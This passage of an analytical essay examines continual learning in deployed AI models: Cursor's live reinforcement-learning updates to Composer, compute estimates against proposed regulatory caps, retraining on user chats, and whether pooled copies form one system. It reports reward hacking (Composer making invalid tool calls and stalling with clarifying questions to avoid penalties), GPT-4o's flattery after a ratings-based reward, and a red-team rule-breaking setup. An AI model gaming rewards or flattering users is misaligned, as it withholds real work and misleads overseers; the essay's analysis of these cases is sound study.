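*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the result is much harder. Training on live sessions avoids this problem because the users are real.

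Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and turning the users' responses into rewards. It then calculates how to adjust all the weights, tests the new version for any serious loss of ability, and deploys it if the results are good. The process takes about five hours.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. Live updating had these effects:

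| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The gains are small, and Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the margins of error or the number of updates behind them. But the test measured ordinary use, so it is decent evidence that one person's sessions can improve another's through the weights.

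The rewards also went wrong at least twice. Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor threw out any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Some questions are useful, but the reward function never scored another question lower than an edit, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

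Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating more likely but also harder to hide, since real users notice when an agent stops doing its job. That seems right, although someone still had to monitor the editing rate. No user had asked for either habit. Both arose from rewards across a great many sessions, and a new checkpoint could pass them on to people whose sessions had not contributed to them.

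### The compute in one update

A forward pass, which is what inference does, takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training adds two backward calculations of about the same size. One traces the error back through the network, and the other works out the change to each weight. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, describes training as "effectively three forward passes". So

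training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of the model. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cassano's figures agree, at about a trillion and 30 billion. The A/B test used the earlier Composer 1.5, and the report doesn't give that model's size, so the estimate applies to an update of Composer 2. With one billion tokens:

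6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

"Billions" could easily mean ten billion, which would take 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Both figures assume that Cursor trains on each token once and updates every weight, as it did in the main reinforcement-learning run for Composer 2. They leave out the extra arithmetic for long contexts, the tests, and the work of turning users' responses into rewards.

Spread over five hours, the larger figure is about 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Aguirre's rate cap. That would take around 100 H100s running at their theoretical peak, or perhaps 300 in practice.

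The causal definition also counts the sessions that supplied the tokens. Those sessions add 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, which raises the total for each cycle from 6 to 8, or about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP for ten billion tokens. At that pace, Composer would need more than 200 years of continuous updates to add 10^27 FLOP and reach the total cap.

The measured rate jumps at each update, as it does with a shared store. For an agent that produces an output every ten seconds, the rate reaches 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s when the agent moves to a new checkpoint. This is more than twice the cap, although the average rate over the cycle is only 0.14% of the cap.

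A much larger service would come closer to the caps. Providers have little reason to train on every token they handle, but one that did would use about four times as much compute as one with frozen weights, because training on a token takes three times as much compute as running the model on it. ChatGPT used an estimated 10^18 FLOP/s in early 2025. Training on every token would have raised that to 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 4% of the rate cap. At that rate, it would reach the total cap in about eight years.

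### Which sessions affect which

Number the checkpoints in the order in which they go into service, and let θₖ be the weights of checkpoint k. In its simplest form, the update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η × (average of gᵢ over the sessions collected on checkpoint k)

where gᵢ is the push from session i and η sets the size of the step. A session on checkpoint k can therefore affect another session through the weights only if a later checkpoint serves the other one. Suppose Ana and Ben both use checkpoint 7 at ten o'clock. Nothing that Ana does can reach Ben's session, however long they both work. If Ben comes back in the afternoon and gets checkpoint 8, her morning session may have changed his replies very slightly.

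Of any two such sessions, only the one on the earlier checkpoint can influence the other. People can still affect each other in turn, since Ben's afternoon session can affect what Ana gets the next day. Composer's cycle allows almost five rounds a day, or about 1,750 a year, and Tab's allows 12 to 16 a day.

While training Composer 2, Cursor let its servers switch to new weights partway through a simulated session. If a provider did this with real users, two agents that ran for days could affect each other through the weights before either finished.

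Averaging makes each session's share of the update tiny. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles 25 to 33 million in one cycle. If Cursor uses them all equally, leaving one out changes the average by roughly one part in 30 million. That still breaks noninterference, but no one could detect it in a reply. Something only one user knows will also almost certainly leave no trace, unless training gives that session unusual weight.

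Averaging weight updates across sessions does not weaken a change that most of the sessions share. If users of a new programming library keep rejecting the same outdated command, their sessions shift the weights in the same direction, and the next checkpoint will probably suggest that command less often.

The chips that run a model's sessions can be far from the chips that train it. Cursor trained Composer 2 on one cluster, but the copies of the model that produced the practice sessions ran on several clusters in the US and Europe. Each training step changed the weights so little that the difference compressed to a few gigabytes. According to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran those copies, a step took 5 to 15 minutes. Sending 5 gigabytes every ten minutes takes about 67 megabits a second, which many home internet connections can manage. A limit on fast connections between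 chips would therefore restrict the training cluster, but not where the sessions it links could run.

Aguirre's human cut-off probably doesn't stop the compute count here, because a programmer who accepts or rejects a suggestion judges it without changing it. Aguirre exempts trials that a person discards, but a rejected suggestion still changes the weights through its negative reward. As with a shared store, only restoring an earlier copy of the model would remove the sessions' compute from later answers.

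### Why change the weights at all?

Shared stores already let sessions learn from one another, and they are much easier to inspect than updated weights. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in his August 2026 essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that notes can't replace practice. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom plays for a single session and writes notes for the next. He thinks no student will play well on the first try, however long the line gets, because the experience eventually has to go into a brain.

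*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents as updating stored state, weights or both. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests a method, developed at Microsoft, that updates stored state first and then weights. In the experiment, a model plays a game and writes notes on what it has learned, adding to them after each attempt. Training then moves the notes into the weights.

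For the second step, the researchers make a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, and give it the notes e along with the state of the game x. The model in training, the student, sees only x. It writes a reply y, and training reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities at each token:

loss = average over t of KL( π_student(· | x, y before t) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y before t) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A student that reaches zero behaves as if it had read the notes. The method needs only text that describes what happened, such as "you hit a wall", and no scores from users.

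The two small games were a 3-by-3 grid with two holes to avoid and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target. The researchers withheld the rules. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved Sokoban 7.5% of the time with no experience, 18.2% with notes in its context, and 21.4% after the notes had been trained into its weights. On the grid, a model with 1.7 billion parameters went from 7.3% to 23.8% with notes and 31.1% after training.

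So the weights carried somewhat more than the notes, which mildly supports the saxophone argument, but most of the gain on Sokoban had already come from the text. The experiment also suggests that a provider could link many sessions and gain very little. When the researchers trained on raw records of the games instead of notes, the model solved 7.8%, practically the same as with no experience. Notes from a larger model also helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model less than its own notes did (22.7% against 31.1% after training).

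On the grid, the model's replies had shrunk to about 70% of their original length by the third round. This kind of learning can therefore lower the compute per task, much as shared memory reduced the number of searches in Rezazadeh and colleagues' tests.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, tested updates on a moving target. One model had to follow a complicated set of rules while another kept inventing new ways to make it break them. The defender, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, learned from 100 such scenarios in five groups of 20. The system changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, and loaded each new version while the model was in use. Two H100s were enough, one for training and one for inference. The researchers compared three training algorithms with simply putting past examples in the context:

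| Method | Success on scenarios not yet seen | Later drop on earlier scenarios | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| Weight updates (REINFORCE++) | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| Weight updates (PPO) | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Weight updates (SDPO) | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

SDPO did best, probably because it learns from written feedback as well as from a score. Examples in the context didn't help at all, although text did much better in the Microsoft experiment. The attacker adapted as the defender improved, so old examples may not have helped much.

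Just 100 scenarios nearly tripled the success rate, while Cursor needs billions of tokens for a gain of a few percent, presumably because the tasks differ. Here a program checked whether the defender had followed the rules, and every scenario tested the same narrow skill. When feedback is that clear, a handful of sessions can change a model a great deal, and the averaging protects later users much less. Neither experiment pooled sessions from real people with different aims, so the Cursor test remains the better guide to ordinary use.

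### What still limits the method

Networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the table above, even the best method lost 4.2 points on earlier scenarios. Dong and colleagues tested whether their model could still follow general written instructions after learning the grid game. It did nearly as well as before when it trained on replies it had written itself, but its score clearly fell when it trained on the teacher's replies.

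Reusing old data can also backfire. Fallah and colleagues kept past scenarios for further training, and success improved as they let the data get older, up to a limit of 25 updates. With one of the algorithms, a limit of 50 made performance collapse. A developer can't simply save up sessions for whenever it's convenient, at least with these methods. (Training a later model on stored chats works differently.)

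Live feedback is also noisy. A programmer may delete a good edit after changing plans, or keep a bad one without reading it, so Cursor needs very large batches to make progress even with fresh data. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but an agent that works alone for hours may get only one response, at the end. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be rarer but clearer, because it will cover a finished piece of work.

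A developer can test the safety of a frozen model for months, but a five-hour update cycle leaves at most a few hours to test each checkpoint. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen model isn't safe either, because the world changes around it. Yet the ride-hailing company Lyft, one of their own examples, was cautious when it introduced an algorithm in 2021 that kept learning how to match drivers with riders. It ran extensive trials that switched back and forth between the old and new methods before using the algorithm everywhere, and its engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". When a model learns from many strangers, there is also a risk that someone will deliberately teach it a harmful habit, which Dwarkesh Patel lists among the unsolved problems.

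### One set of weights or many

Developers could also keep updates separate for each user or company instead of pooling them. The startup Engram proposes this, and Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Separate weights for one person would link that person's sessions in the same way as user memory, while separate weights for a company would link its employees' sessions to one another but not to those of anyone outside.

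Giving users separate weights makes a model expensive to serve, because sessions with different weights can't share a batch. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 sequences use the same weights at once, and that a lone user with separate weights might cost at least 100 times as much to serve.

A rough calculation gives similar numbers. The chip is fully busy when the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights from memory. With 16-bit weights, that happens at a batch size of about

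(total parameters ÷ active parameters) × (FLOP/s ÷ bytes read per second).

An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the batch should be about 18 × 295, or 5,300 sequences, for calculation to take as long as reading. Composer 2 uses a smaller share of its parameters, so its batch should be about 9,600. A chip serving one user reads only the active parameters, so reading takes about 295 times as long as calculating, rather than 5,300 or 9,600 times.

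This cost favours pooling for ordinary users, most of whom couldn't afford separate weights. A large company could if its staff and agents kept thousands of sequences going at once, because that is enough to fill a batch without other users.

How a regulator counts compute could strengthen that pressure. A model serving one user does no more arithmetic per token than a shared model, but it leaves chips idle. Those idle chips would count toward a cap on chip capacity, but not toward a cap on the FLOP/s actually performed. Dzhulgakov puts a full copy of Composer 2's weights at about one terabyte, which takes at least 13 H100s to hold. If every user needed a separate copy, about 7,700 simultaneous users would bring a provider to 10^20 FLOP/s of capacity, even though none of their sessions affected any other. The provider could get far below the cap by moving them all to one pooled model, so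 a capacity cap meant to restrain linked sessions would give providers a reason to link them.

Adapters might avoid the problem. If each user's learning fits into a small adapter like the one in the CLaaS test, everyone can share the large frozen model, and the chip has to read only a little extra for each user. Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of the penalty is for the case where what a company needs its model to learn requires changing the full weights. Nobody seems to have shown yet how much of what a model must learn for a job can fit in an adapter.

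Providers have other reasons to pool what their models learn from different customers. A model that learns from all its users improves faster with more of them, so the leading provider could pull further ahead. Dwarkesh expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to refuse their best models to those who don't. He also expects them to find ways to merge many customers' separate weights back into the main model. If they do, separate weights will keep one company's sessions from affecting another's only until the next merge.

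## Retraining later models on user conversations

Periodic retraining usually takes months to reach users, while Cursor's updates took hours. But it involves far more people, many of them by default.

### Who may train on what

ChatGPT's setting for training on conversations, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Anthropic makes people choose whether to allow training. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose to keep using Claude. In Gemini, a single setting, Keep Activity, controls both whether Google saves chats and whether it may train on them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

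Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on the questions people in the EU ask its AI, as it already did elsewhere. Europeans can object through a form. PolitiFact found no such option for people who use the chatbot. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026), the journalist Samantha Cole reports that in October 2026 she saw the option to object when her connection appeared to come from London, but not when it came from the United States.

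Retention periods differ too. *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists OpenAI's, and *How long do you store my data?* lists Anthropic's.

| Company | When it may train on a consumer's chats | How long it keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user turns the setting off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Up to 5 years, without the user's identity, if the user allows training; otherwise a 30-day policy applies |
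| Google | While Keep Activity is on | 18 months by default, or up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat |
| Meta | When people use its AI, unless they have successfully objected | No stated period |

Rating a reply can override an opt-out. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google's equivalent policy covers the last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic may also train misuse-detection models on conversations that its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* Temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini, and incognito chats in Claude, are not used for ordinary training.

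Businesses mostly get different terms. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business products or its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models) unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's consumer setting doesn't apply to its commercial services. But when a shop uses Meta's AI to answer its customers, Meta may use the messages to improve that AI.

Opting out keeps a person's chats out of later models, but that person still gets a model trained on other people's chats. After a person opts out, Anthropic stops using their old chats for future training, but doesn't take them out of training runs already in progress or models it has finished.

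When a user's training setting is on, OpenAI may train later models on what ChatGPT remembers about that person as well as on the chats themselves. A summary meant for one account could then slightly affect how those models respond to everyone.

### From a chat to a later model

Raw chats contain names, duplicates and wrong answers, so developers filter them before training. According to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic separates each chat from its user ID and filters or obscures sensitive details. OpenAI (2025) built a model called Privacy Filter to find and mask details such as phone numbers in training data. Meta also removes duplicates and low-quality material.

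Large services have far more chat text than they can usefully train on. At a billion messages a day and 500 tokens a reply, ChatGPT in early 2025 would have produced about 180 trillion tokens a year, roughly 14 times the dataset used to train VaultGemma. Most of that was presumably homework help and recipes, which would add little to a new model's training. So it matters a great deal which chats companies select for training, and they don't publish that information.

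The developer then needs a way to tell which replies are good. Google's reviewers judge whether replies were inaccurate, harmful or otherwise poor, and suggest better ones. Training a model to imitate good replies is called supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic also has a model judge outputs against written principles, such as preferring the reply that best respects people's privacy.

Ratings and comparisons can train a reward model, a second network that predicts which replies people will like. It gives each reply a score r, and a standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

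Pr(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded preferences. The reward model can then score millions of new replies that no person reads, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to write replies that score well.

Developers can train on user data during pre-training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, or during post-training, when they shape its behaviour. Repeating post-training is generally quicker than training a new model from scratch. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in about its first year, or one every two to three months. Meta adds people's interactions to its datasets continuously, but those interactions can't affect anyone's session until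 a model trained on them goes into service.

### Learning from what users say next

Users don't rate most chats, but their next message often makes their opinion clear. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICLR) introduces two ways to train models using these follow-up messages. Its data come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so a developer could use these methods to learn from people it never served.

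The first way uses users' complaints. Suppose Ana asks a model for a packing list, gets two pages, and replies "shorter, and I'm going by train". The model rewrites its answer to meet her objection. This produces a pair of replies to the same request x, with the rewrite as the better reply y⁺ and the original as the worse reply y⁻.

The second way summarises a user's long-term conversations as a persona p, and a reward model uses this persona to score possible replies. A software engineer and a ten-year-old might ask the same question but prefer very different answers. Without the persona, the reward model would average their preferences.

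Both feed into preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs directly. With the persona added, a common form of the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺ | x, p) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | x, p)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, p) ÷ π₀(y⁻ | x, p)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the relative probabilities the model assigns to the two replies. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely than π₀ to give the better reply and less likely to give the worse one.

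Both versions beat strong baselines at personalisation and following instructions, and similar feedback also improved results on reasoning tests. This is decent evidence that ordinary conversations contain useful training signal even when users don't click a rating button. It is weaker evidence about how the big chatbots are trained, because their developers don't say whether they use similar methods.

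### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

A failure at OpenAI shows more clearly how one group's ratings can affect every user. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI said the following week that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

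A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.7 on both. If clicks make up 10% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.70. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.68. Training now pushes the model toward flattery, even though nobody's taste has changed and no single click matters.

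The results of OpenAI's standard tests and its A/B test with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready specifically measured flattery.

The clicks were only one of several changes, and OpenAI didn't publish a measurement of their separate effect. Still, the case shows that pooled ratings can contribute to a change in behaviour for everyone, including people who never rated anything. OpenAI also found that user memory sometimes made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

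### The goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could select. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

Responses in ChatGPT's Nerdy style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other responses. This was partly because the style's standing instructions were to use playful language. But when OpenAI compared replies to the same tasks, the reward for the Nerdy style also tended to be higher for replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

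The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and they rose by nearly the same proportion either way. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite this as an example of training one tendency and unintentionally changing another.

The habit of mentioning goblins seems to have passed between models as well. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards playful replies, some of which mention goblins, and developers then use model-written replies for supervised fine-tuning, which makes goblins more likely still. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

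The original cause was a reward OpenAI designed, not users' chats or ratings, so the goblins are not an example of one customer's session affecting another's. They are relevant because the habit spread through model output, which is also half of every stored chat. OpenAI didn't isolate how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from the reused replies. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the faulty reward, so the reward itself may have caused some of the increase.

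### Does a person in the chat stop the count?

Under Aguirre's causal definition, a model trained on an earlier model's replies inherits the computation that produced them, including the earlier model's entire training. His human cut-off would exclude this inherited computation if a person had significantly changed the input. Since every chat involves a person, a developer could argue that the cut-off always applies.

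The user's own messages are easy to classify. Ana wrote "shorter, and I'm going by train" herself, and although a model's reply prompted her to write it, the cut-off was made to exclude cases like this. If a developer trained only on what users typed, the new model would inherit nothing from the earlier one, except through text that users had pasted from a chatbot.

The model's replies usually remain in the training data exactly as it wrote them. Ana changed the conversation a great deal but left the model's reply untouched, so whether she changed "the input" depends on whether the input is the whole conversation or each message. The message seems the better unit, because otherwise a developer could have a large model write a million textbooks, ask someone to type "thanks" under each, and train on them without counting the compute used to write them.

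The rewritten packing list is a harder case. Ana decided what was wrong with the original, which is arguably the most important contribution, but a model wrote all of the new version. If Aguirre's aim is to ensure that a loop passes through human judgement, her complaint should perhaps count. However, his wording requires a change to the input, and Ana only requested one.

A labeller's rating is even harder to count as a change because it leaves the text as it was, like a programmer's response to a Cursor suggestion. Aguirre's exemption for discarded trials might cover replies that a labeller throws out altogether, but not replies that the developer keeps, or the worse reply in a pair used for training. A better response that a Google reviewer writes from scratch is different because its author is human.

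An engineer's choice of data can't be enough to stop the compute count. Someone at the company always chooses what goes into a training run, so the count would stop at every run. That would also contradict Aguirre's treatment of distillation, where the larger model's training counts even though an engineer chose that model as the teacher.

Suppose each model in a series takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP of new training, and the chats that the next one learns from take another 4 × 10^25. That second figure is about what ChatGPT used in a year at its early 2025 rate. If the count never stops, the Training Compute of the nth model is

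n × (3 × 10^26) + (n − 1) × (4 × 10^25)

The third model comes to 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP, just under the total cap of 10^27, and the fourth is over it. The different readings give:

| What stops the count | Fourth model's Training Compute |
|---|---|
| Only a person rewriting the reply, which nobody does | 1.32 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The user's typing, but the developer also trains on other model output | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
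| The user's typing, or a rating on every chat, with no other model output | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The engineer's choice of data | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

The second row assumes that generating the other output takes negligible compute. Excluding the chats then lowers the count by only about 9%, because most of the inherited compute comes from training earlier models, and a single unedited reply from any source is enough to add that training to the count. Developers do use other model output. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company increasingly uses synthetic data. Meta also generates synthetic data. So even a ruling that excluded users' chats would probably not reset the count in practice.

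With a strict cut-off, the total cap covers a whole family of models over its lifetime. A developer that had used 6 × 10^26 FLOP on one model could use at most 4 × 10^26 on a successor that learned from its replies, minus the compute used by the chats. After that, it would have to start again from data containing no model output, which gets harder every year. This matters less while each generation uses several times more compute than the last, because the latest run makes up most of the total. It matters most once the cap stops developers from increasing the compute they use for each generation.

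Unlike a shared store, chats used for training count towards the total cap whether the cap applies to outputs or to training, because they are part of Training Compute.

### What a delay of months changes

Sessions linked only by periodic retraining can reasonably be treated as independent for the rate cap. Ana's ideas can't help Ben's agent until the next release, and that delay rules out the fast, coordinated effort that a rate cap is supposed to prevent.

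Taken literally, Aguirre's formula produces the same kind of jump when an agent switches to a new model as it does after a nightly refresh. With ten seconds between outputs, 3 × 10^26 FLOP of new training gives a rate 300,000 times the cap, even if the new model was not trained on user chats. Aguirre almost certainly did not intend the cap to ban software upgrades.

Averaging removes the jump but doesn't necessarily make the sessions independent. If the service with a million agents trained a new model on all of their sessions every six months, each agent's rate would be 10^15 FLOP/s when measured over a day between releases, but at least 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the cap, when measured over the full six months. The delay makes the sessions independent only if the regulator measures over a period much shorter than the time between releases.

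The other argument for independence is that a delay of months gives people time to notice a problem and step in. The two OpenAI cases give this argument little support. With GPT-4o, testers noticed something, but the company released the update anyway. Delay also helps only if people finish investigating one model before they start training the next. OpenAI first saw the goblin pattern in November 2025 but had not found the cause when GPT-5.5 began training.

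The delay between a conversation and retraining on it may also shrink. A developer that retrains on stored chats every six months could move to every month, then every week, until it is in effect updating its model's weights live. Any rule that exempts periodic retraining from the rate cap therefore needs a minimum interval between retraining runs.

The total cap has no such time limit, since Aguirre counts earlier computation however old it is. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise run a very large model on hard problems for a year, store its best answers as chats, and train a new model on them without counting the earlier computation. This would be distillation, and the delay wouldn't make the new model any less capable.

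The argument against counting a predecessor's training compute toward a new model is that most chats add very little. A developer might use a few thousand old conversations only to make the new model less wordy, yet all of the predecessor's training compute would count. Casper and colleagues suggest a six-month window for a developer's own public releases. Applying that window to stored conversations is a possible compromise, but it would mostly reward developers for waiting, because a chat often takes about six months to reach a new model anyway.

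## Does pooled learning make many sessions one system?

A causal count can show that a million sessions affected one another, but not that they amount to one AI. People who write and read the books in one library affect one another too. A rate cap limits one AI system, so adding up the compute of linked sessions takes a further argument. The most promising one starts from what the sessions learn together:

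1. A rate cap exists to limit how much one AI can think and do in a given time.
2. Copies of a model that pool what they learn gain abilities that none would gain alone in that time.
3. These gains grow with the copies' total compute.
4. A regulator should therefore count the copies together.

The first premise comes fairly directly from Aguirre's worry about AI that outruns the people in charge of it. Most of the support for the second comes from Dwarkesh Patel and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, although neither was writing about compute caps.

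### What copies gain by pooling

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that AI could not yet replace most office workers because it didn't get better with practice. He expected a sudden jump once it could learn this way, because AIs in different jobs would "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". In effect, one AI would be learning every job in the world, and it might become superintelligent without further improvements in algorithms.

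Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of job and each takes six months to learn. One agent learning them in turn would need 500 years, while 1,000 copies that could merge what they learned would need six months. In theory, a single agent running 1,000 times faster would also need six months, and a rate cap restricts that kind of speed-up. The copies might do better in practice, since even a very fast agent has to wait for customers to reply.

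Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) explains why copies of a network can share knowledge much faster than people can. Each of thousands of identical copies studies different data and works out how it would change its own weights. Every copy then applies the average of all the changes. This works because a given weight has the same role in every copy. Knowledge that depends on the quirks of one brain or analog machine can't be shared this way, so the learner has to imitate the teacher, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

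In an interview clip transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits. A person talks at about 150 words, or 200 tokens, a minute. Even at the maximum of 16.6 bits per token, saying a trillion bits would take more than 570 years of non-stop talking.

That comparison overstates how much the copies share, because a trillion bits is the size of the message rather than the amount learned. Hinton is also describing training. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it". When GPT-4 came out, this was roughly true of the copies inside a training run, but not of the copies answering users, because their weights were frozen.

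Updating models' weights while they are deployed brings them closer to his description. In reply to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which developers add a training run on experience from real jobs every week and eventually every day. In the scenario, a clumsy version of this works in early 2027. Cursor was already updating Composer about every five hours in March 2026, though only for programming.

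Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a more specific picture from the writer Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which combines it in batches. The central model is plainly one system, but it is much less obvious that the agents are parts of it.

So the second premise is probably true, but Hu and colleagues measured small gains from shared memory, and Cursor measured small gains from live updates. Patel's forecast is about systems that learn on the job as well as people do. In December 2025, he thought such systems might take another five to ten years.

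### Can notes pass on a skill?

If Patel is right that a line of students could never pass on how to play the saxophone through written notes, the second premise is much weaker for shared stores than for weights. He had the same problem with Claude Code, a programming agent that replaces a long session with a summary when its context window fills up. The agent would then often undo an optimisation he had worked hard to find with the model, because the summary left out the reason for it. When he wrote an essay with the model, it started to make good suggestions after he had corrected a few paragraphs, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned about his style.

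The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts that the saxophone lesson is hopeless. He argues that the notes could run to a million tokens, with far more available to look up, and that the teacher could rewind time and send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as necessary. The notes can also contain tools, and he is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. For the lost optimisation, he suggests leaving a comment in the code to explain it, as human programmers do.

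*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, argues that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, which stay in the context, and detailed documentation, which it can look up. Suppose the context holds a million tokens, a task takes half of that, and each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories. At ten tasks a day, the memories fill the remaining space in 50 days. By then a new model may be out, which would inherit the notes and compress them.

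According to the essay, notes can give a model the right information, but greater intelligence comes only with the next generation of models. The essay also proposes training models to take better notes by scoring how well a fresh copy performs with them, though the author had not tried this.

Who is right probably depends on the skill. A store can pass on a procedure or a program completely, but it is worse at passing on judgements that people find hard to put into words. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one, when her lab has its own way of preparing slides. The experimental results are also mixed, since text in the context helped in Dong and colleagues' test but not in Fallah and colleagues'.

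The saxophone example also has a weakness that comes from Hinton's point. The students in the line all have different brains, whereas a copy of a model writes notes for a reader with exactly the same weights. (Notes from a larger model helped Dong and colleagues' smallest model less than its own notes did.)

A regulator shouldn't ignore shared stores of notes, even if notes can't transmit skill. Agents can use text to divide up a job, report a dead end or say which file is broken, and none of this requires new skills. Weight updates mainly affect what the copies can do, while shared stores mainly affect how quickly they can do it together, which is closer to what a rate cap is meant to limit.

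### More copies, smaller gains

Diminishing returns weaken the third premise. Patel expects each of the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a lot on the job and the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed.

A simple calculation shows why. If a lesson comes up in one job out of 1,000, the chance that at least one of n copies meets it, with one job each, is

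1 − 0.999^n

which is 63% for 1,000 copies and more than 99% for 5,000. A pool of a million copies would meet the same lesson about a thousand times, and all but the first few would be of little use.

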